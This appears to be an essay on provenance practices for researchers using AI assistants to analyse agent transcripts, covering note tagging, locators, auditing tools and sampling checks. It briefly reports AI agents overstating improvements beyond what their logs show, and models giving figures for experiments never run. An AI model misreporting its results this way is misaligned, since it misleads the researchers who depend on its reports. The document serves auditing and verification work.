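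Gautam and Choi's participants showed few signs of the illusion. Seven of them found AI output generic or shallow, and one said of a summary, "I basically know all of it". But nobody tested their understanding by asking them to explain a finding without help. Many had started their doctorates before AI tools were widespread, so they had learned to do research without these tools. The misinformation professor was more worried about students, who might not know when a piece of information applies.

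The two problems can make each other worse. If the researcher feels she understands why run 31 took so long, she has less reason to reopen the transcript, even if she remembers the explanation came from the model. Contamination also undermines the best reply to Messeri and Crockett. A division of labour works when people know whose work they rely on, because they can then ask how reliable it is. If the researcher thinks she saw the cause of the delay in the transcript herself, she won't ask how reliable the model is.

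## Practices that keep sources separate and the evidence for them

A researcher can discount a model's claims only if she knows which claims came from the model. People often forget this within a week, so most practices that keep sources separate consist of recording each claim's source while they still remember it. The University of Bayreuth's press release on Zindulka and colleagues' experiment similarly recommends documenting how content came about from the outset instead of relying on later recall.

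Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these practices prevents evidence contamination. The evidence for them comes from memory experiments and from software trials that measured other things, such as how many errors people found in a report. This is enough to recommend the practices that take seconds, but the lack of direct evidence matters more for those that take hours.

### Before the conversation

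The researcher can read some of the 40 transcripts and write down what she finds before she discusses them with her assistant. If her notes predate the first conversation, nothing in them can have come from the model. In six months she won't be able to tell from memory whether a finding was hers or the model's, but she can check the date on the file.

She should draw those transcripts at random. In the example she read the first 12, and early runs may differ from later ones. If she had drawn 12 at random and found the file check in 10, she could defend a claim about "most runs" without relying on the model. If the agent had made the check in only 20 of the 40 runs, a random draw of 12 would include 10 or more runs with the check about once in 145 tries.

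Her notes should also say what counts as a check, including whether it's enough for the agent to list the folder's contents without opening the file. The model may use a looser definition than hers, and she won't notice unless she has written hers down.

She can also test the assistant against her notes by asking it about runs she has already read. If it reports a check in run 5, where there was none, she learns something about its error rate before relying on it for the other 28.

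Reading the notes first prevents the model's description from influencing what the researcher looks for. One experiment seems to count against this order, since Wiechert and colleagues found no misinformation effect when the misleading version came before the original. But their participants had only their memories to rely on, while the researcher's notes will still contain "run 5: no check", whatever she later remembers.

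At 40 minutes each, 12 transcripts take a full working day to read, and saving that time may be why she wanted an assistant. She could read five instead, which would tell her much less about the 40 runs but still give her some observations of her own and a rough test of the model.

### Notes during the conversation

The easiest practice is to tag every note as observed, model-reported or inferred. "Observed" means the note-taker read it in a transcript herself, and "inferred" means she worked it out from other notes. To choose a tag, she has to name the claim's source within minutes of learning the claim, when she almost certainly knows where it came from. The best evidence for this practice is Lindsay and Johnson's finding that asking people for the source of information can prevent errors. Their participants answered soon after reading, and someone who tags a note as she writes it answers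 even sooner.

A note without a tag should count as having an unknown source, even if it sounds like an observation. If the assistant will read the notes too, "model-reported, unchecked" is a safer tag than "model-reported". In Kwon's test of false claims in an agent's memory, most models responded to a word expressing doubt but not to a phrase naming the source.

An observed note also needs a locator and a short quotation. The quotation preserves the exact wording, which fades from memory first, and it exposes a wrong locator because the words on that line won't match. Numbers need more context. *AI-Assisted Literature Work*, teaching material from the University of British Columbia's School of Population and Public Health, describes a tool that found the right table in a paper but read 0.81 as 0.79. It recommends recording every number with its row, column, table, page and surrounding text,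 then looking up each value a second time.

A number can also be copied correctly but mislabelled. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing reports by AI financial analysts, records exactly where each number appears in the source document. It then compares the agent's description of each number with what the number measures in the source. This would catch a profit figure copied correctly from the wrong year.

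Keeping model text in a separate file helps a researcher track which material came from the model. If she pastes a model's paragraph into her notes and edits it over several days, the wording gradually becomes hers and nothing shows where it came from. With a separate file, she can refer to the model's statement by date and message number, though she loses the convenience of having everything on one page. The evidence for this practice is indirect. Lindsay found that people confuse sources more easily when the circumstances are similar, but nobody has tested whether using two files makes the circumstances different enough to help.

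She should also keep a log of her prompts, because an answer doesn't show what she asked. The UBC School of Population and Public Health demonstrates this with a request to summarise how three papers use a statistical technique. The model gave a superficial summary in a fresh conversation, but when the user had just supplied a theoretical connection between the papers, it repeated that connection and sounded like an expert. Anyone who kept only the answer would think the model had discovered the connection, whereas a log of prompts would show that the user had supplied it. This was a classroom demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

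Software can keep such a log automatically, but it can't record what a person was thinking. *Suzuri* (Wang, 2026) describes an editor in which researchers and AI agents work on the same files. Wang ran a log-analysis tool on the session that produced the paper. The tool checked for eight stages of research and found evidence of two, literature search and writing. It found no evidence of the idea stage, although working out the paper's central ideas had been the session's main intellectual work. Likewise, a log can show that the researcher opened run 4, but not that she noticed the file check in it.

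Wang also plans for the editor to record whether the author typed each passage, pasted it or had an agent write it, though the version Wang describes doesn't do this yet. Even that record won't show where a claim came from. If a researcher reads the model's claim and types it in her own words, the editor will correctly record that she typed it, and the claim will look more like her own observation than if she had pasted it.

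### The notebook entry, rewritten

The researcher's original note was "looks before it leaps, mostly". With tags, locators and quotations, it might look like this.

| Tag | Note | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | In 10 of the 12 transcripts read (runs 1–12), the agent opened the file before its first edit. | Run 4, line 88: "open settings.yaml". First edit at line 93. Line numbers for the other nine are in the tally file. |
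| Observed | Runs 5 and 11 contain no check. | Run 5, line 6: "edit settings.yaml". No earlier command opens the file. |
| Model-reported, unchecked | "The agent generally verifies files before editing." | Chat log, Wednesday, message 41. Reply to "It usually looks at the file first, doesn't it?" The model named no runs. |
| Inferred | The agent probably checks first in most of the 40 runs. | Based on the 10 of 12. Those were the first 12 runs, not a random draw. |

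This entry takes a few minutes longer to write, not counting the tally. Because of it, she writes a different sentence on Monday: "In 10 of the 12 runs we read, the agent opened the file before its first edit." She can add that a model described the same pattern in general terms and that nobody has checked the other 28 runs. But the log shows that the model was answering a leading question, so she might leave its statement out.

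### A standard format for provenance

Programs can exchange records like these only if they share a format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has one called PROV. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic categories. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a chart or a sentence. An *activity* happens over time and uses entities or generates new ones. An *agent* is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

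Suppose the researcher writes about run 22, which she never opened. A PROV record of her sentence would contain two activities:

- On Wednesday, *summarising* used the transcript of run 22 and generated the statement "the agent checked first". The responsible agent was the model, acting on the researcher's behalf.
- On Monday, *drafting* used that statement and generated a sentence in the paper. The responsible agent was the researcher.

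The transcript, the statement and the sentence are the entities. The only route from the sentence back to the transcript passes through the model's summarising. If the researcher had also read run 22 and used her notes on it, a second route would bypass the model. A program could therefore search a draft for sentences connected to the evidence only through a model.

That search would work only if someone had correctly recorded what the researcher used when drafting. If she filled in the record on Monday from a contaminated memory, she would list the transcript as her source instead of the model's statement. The program would then find a direct route to the evidence and pass the sentence.

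PROV's basic categories also don't cover whether the transcript supports the sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that such a record shows what a system ran but not why a claim is correct.

### A laboratory notebook for people and AI agents

Ordinary laboratory notes can easily lose their sources. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) reports an audit of a working materials laboratory's electronic notebook, in which both people and AI agents kept records. For six studies recorded by hand, the audit compared 26 stored numbers with the values that the notebook's software extracted from the attached measurement files. Thirteen matched, four differed and nine had no counterpart, and one entry gave an implausible coating thickness of 319.4 metres.

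The 13 numbers that didn't match weren't necessarily wrong, because the software couldn't extract some quantities, but there was no way to check from the notebook. One entry listed a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while rereading the file produced 8.97. Nothing in the database showed whether someone had changed the file, updated the software or selected different measurements.

AI agents had recorded two further studies, naming the source file for every number they reported. Penkov and Shen spot-checked some of these numbers, and all of those matched the files. But the agents wrote their results in running text and left the notebook's results table empty, so the notebook couldn't check them automatically.

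Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook to label every number with one of four sources. "Reader" means software extracted the number from a file, "derived" means the notebook calculated it with a stored formula, "manual" means a person typed it, and "unknown" means nobody gave a source. If someone edits a reader value, its source changes to manual.

For each reader value, the notebook stores the file and the software version, and it can also store any choices the user made during the analysis. Such choices can greatly change a result. The measured height of one coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on the reference area used. The researcher's definition of a file check is also such a choice, which is another reason to write it down.

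The redesigned notebook can repeat every extraction and flag numbers that have changed. In a trial, AI agents recorded two new studies, with instructions to store only extracted or calculated numbers. All 46 numbers passed the check, as expected, since it ran the same software on the same files. A script that didn't use the notebook's software provided stronger evidence, reproducing 44 of the numbers closely and the other two to within 10%.

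The evidence comes from one laboratory, and Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook. The new version hasn't been through months of routine use. The audit still suggests caution about the tag "observed". People had themselves typed the numbers that nobody could trace, so the researcher can't treat a note in her own words as proof that she read something, and she needs the locator to check it.

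If the researcher writes 50 notes a week and spends an extra 30 seconds on each, such records take her an extra 25 minutes a week. The most common objection to them is that they take too long, but tracing a single claim without a locator could take longer than that, because she might have to search 28 transcripts. Agents can also do some of the work. In this laboratory they typically made entries one or two seconds apart, compared with 9 to 23 seconds for people. But a locator from an agent is itself a model's statement, so a person or an ordinary program still has to confirm that it leads to the right line.

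### Reopening the evidence before writing up

Good notes reduce the risk of contamination, but a researcher will sometimes tag a claim wrongly or write from memory. Before finishing a draft, she should therefore reopen the source transcript for every claim whose removal would change a conclusion.

Reading a draft carefully is no substitute for checking it against the records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims that their AI research system had reported, falsified 25 to make the results look better, and asked AI auditors to find the false ones. They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of false claims found with the share of flagged claims that were false, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 when it had the system's full records and 0.268 when it had only the report. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without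 the records the model must have missed most of the false claims.

The records also have to be well organised. When the auditors examined another system's records, all three missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments. A locator for each claim would help with this problem.

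Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code, and only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had an AI auditor and the full records, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The second group had both more evidence and more help, so the trial doesn't show which mattered. It also doesn't show how many of that group's other 19 findings were real faults rather than false alarms.

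Someone who opens a source still has to decide whether it supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the evidence behind AI agents' work, lists five conditions that current systems often confuse. The table applies them to a draft that cites run 22 for the claim that the agent checks before editing.

| Condition | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|
| A citation is present | The sentence ends with "run 22, line 140". |
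| The source is relevant | Line 140 concerns the configuration file. |
| The source supports the claim | At line 140 the agent opens the file, and its first edit comes later. |
| The source contradicts the claim | The agent had already edited the file at line 120. |
| The draft omits evidence | Run 22 supports the claim, but the draft leaves out run 5. |

Omissions are the hardest problems to find by following citations, because every citation in the draft may be sound. To find them, the researcher has to look at transcripts the draft doesn't cite.

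The UBC School of Population and Public Health teaches researchers to label each claim from an AI tool as verified, ambiguous, not found or in conflict with the source, and then to accept, correct or reject it. The school estimates that clicking a citation and reading the source takes three seconds and catches most misreadings. That may be true when a link leads to one sentence in a paper, but checking a claim about "most runs" requires counting the runs.

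Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how well someone can audit an AI-written report:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations that really support their claims.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the time an expert needs to verify a claim.

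Coverage and soundness can differ widely. Suppose a draft makes 20 claims, 18 of them have a locator, and 9 of those locators lead to a passage that supports the claim. Coverage is 90%, but soundness is only 50%. A reader who saw only the coverage figure would trust the draft too much. Rasheed and colleagues propose the measures and illustrate them with an example, but do not test them in a trial.

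Software could help reviewers find the claims that need attention. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller one or none. If the system links each claim to its evidence and records whether they agree, a reviewer can search for contradicted claims without reading every message.

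In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present a tool that connects an agent's claims to the files, commands and tests behind them. The tool copies the session's raw records, but a model decides which records belong together and which support a claim. The map it produces is therefore partly a model summary and can be wrong in the same ways as other summaries. Kim and colleagues call the map an aid to auditing, not a source of truth, and keep the raw records visible beside it. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions but didn't test it with users.

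### Whether people use the evidence they are shown

People may ignore information about sources even when it is in front of them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that splits a model's answer into separate claims, shows which of them match claims in the source papers, and lists relevant points the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler interface, which linked sentences to passages in the papers, for the other.

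PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the model's text as with a simpler interface. Reliance was scored as 1 if a participant changed none of the text, and closer to 0 the more they rewrote. It averaged 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

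More than half of them mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per text, and some complained that the system was slow. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one wrote. They were also working on unfamiliar papers for a study. The researcher will put her name on her own paper, so she has more reason to act on her doubts. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 other people, some of whom rushed through without using the interface, so the results may understate how often people ignore such displays.

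The reliance measure counts changed words, so someone who checked every claim and found the text sound would change nothing and appear completely reliant. The study shows that greater distrust didn't lead to more editing, but it didn't measure how many errors people caught or what they later remembered about their sources.

A citation can also make an answer look verified when nobody has checked it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

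Locators in the researcher's notes could mislead her in the same way, so she should record whether she has opened each one, for example as "run 22, line 140, not opened". A stricter rule would require her to copy a supporting line from the transcript herself before adding a claim to the draft. This would force her to open the file, whereas she could ignore a display. Nobody has tested this rule either, and it would be too slow to apply to every minor detail.

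### Asking a model to check

Rasheed and colleagues note that when one AI agent reviews another's report, the two often share the same evidence, so the reviewer confirms that the report is consistent but misses errors made earlier. An assistant has the same problem when a user asks whether its own summary is correct and it rereads the summary to answer.

An assistant's confirmation of its own statements may be weak evidence that they are correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that it confirms 95% of its correct statements and 80% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a confirmation raises the probability that a statement is correct from 50% to only 54%. Suppose also that a second model reads the transcript without seeing the summary, and agrees with 95% of the correct statements and 20% of the false ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raises the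 probability from 50% to 83%. In practice, the two models may share more mistakes than this example assumes.

A model is therefore most useful as a checker when it starts a fresh conversation, reads the original transcripts and answers a neutral question such as "What does the agent do before its first edit?" It should cite line numbers, and the researcher should read those lines. Queen and colleagues' results suggest that models can be very good at finding errors under these conditions, but the researcher still has to judge their findings. In one session, a participant pointed to a figure that conflicted with an AI auditor's accusation, and the auditor withdrew it. The auditor was probably right to withdraw the accusation, but a model that gave in to any objection would have withdrawn it too.

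### Repairing a project already affected

If the researcher has already worked for weeks without tags or locators, she can rebuild the record from the evidence in four steps. Thinking harder about where each claim came from won't recover the missing sources.

1. **List the claims.** She goes through her draft and writes down every factual claim, one per line. "The agent checks first because its instructions mention version conflicts" becomes two claims, one about what the agent does and one about why.
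2. **Find the artifact for each claim without asking the model.** She can use her notes, an ordinary text search and the transcripts themselves. When she finds a passage that seems to support the claim, she records the locator.
3. **Downgrade every claim that has no locator.** It may still be true, so she doesn't have to delete it. But she can no longer write "we observed", and no conclusion should depend on it until she finds support.
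4. **Check the rest.** She rereads the evidence for every claim that carries weight. From the remaining claims she draws a random sample and checks each one just as carefully.

The second step excludes the model because it may report support for a claim even when there is none. The UBC School of Population and Public Health material describes asking 25 AI systems for a paper's result from a configuration that the paper had never tested. Nineteen systems rejected the question, but six gave figures, and two of those added a correction afterwards. The researcher would be making a similar request if she told the assistant to find the passage showing that the agent checked in run 22. A fresh model can help later, when she has her own list and wants to know what she missed.

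The sample in the fourth step has to be random. If she checks only the claims she feels least sure of, she will miss the contaminated ones that feel like clear memories.

Suppose she samples 30 claims and finds that the transcripts support all of them. This doesn't mean that every claim in the draft is sound. If a share *p* of all the claims is unsupported, the chance that a sample of 30 contains none of them is

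(1 − *p*)³⁰

When *p* is 10%, this chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. When *p* is 9.5%, it is 5%. A clean sample of 30 therefore rules out rates above about 10% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend estimating the highest plausible rate as about 3 divided by the number of cases, which here gives 3/30, or 10%.

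The formula is meant for a sample that is a small fraction of the full set. If the draft contains only 100 claims, a sample of 30 covers nearly a third of them, and the limit is slightly lower. Even so, if 8 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the sample would include none of them about one time in 20.

She would need a sample of 59 claims with no errors to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect the few claims her conclusions depend on, so she checks all of those.

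If one of the 30 claims is unsupported, the limit rises to about 15%. She should then find out how that claim got into the draft. If it came from Wednesday's conversation about runs 13 to 40, she should check everything else from that conversation, because the same fault may have affected all of it.

The repaired list won't change what she remembers. She may still feel that she saw the check in run 22, and retracted information can go on influencing people who know it is wrong. When she revises the paper, she should work from the list, not from memory.
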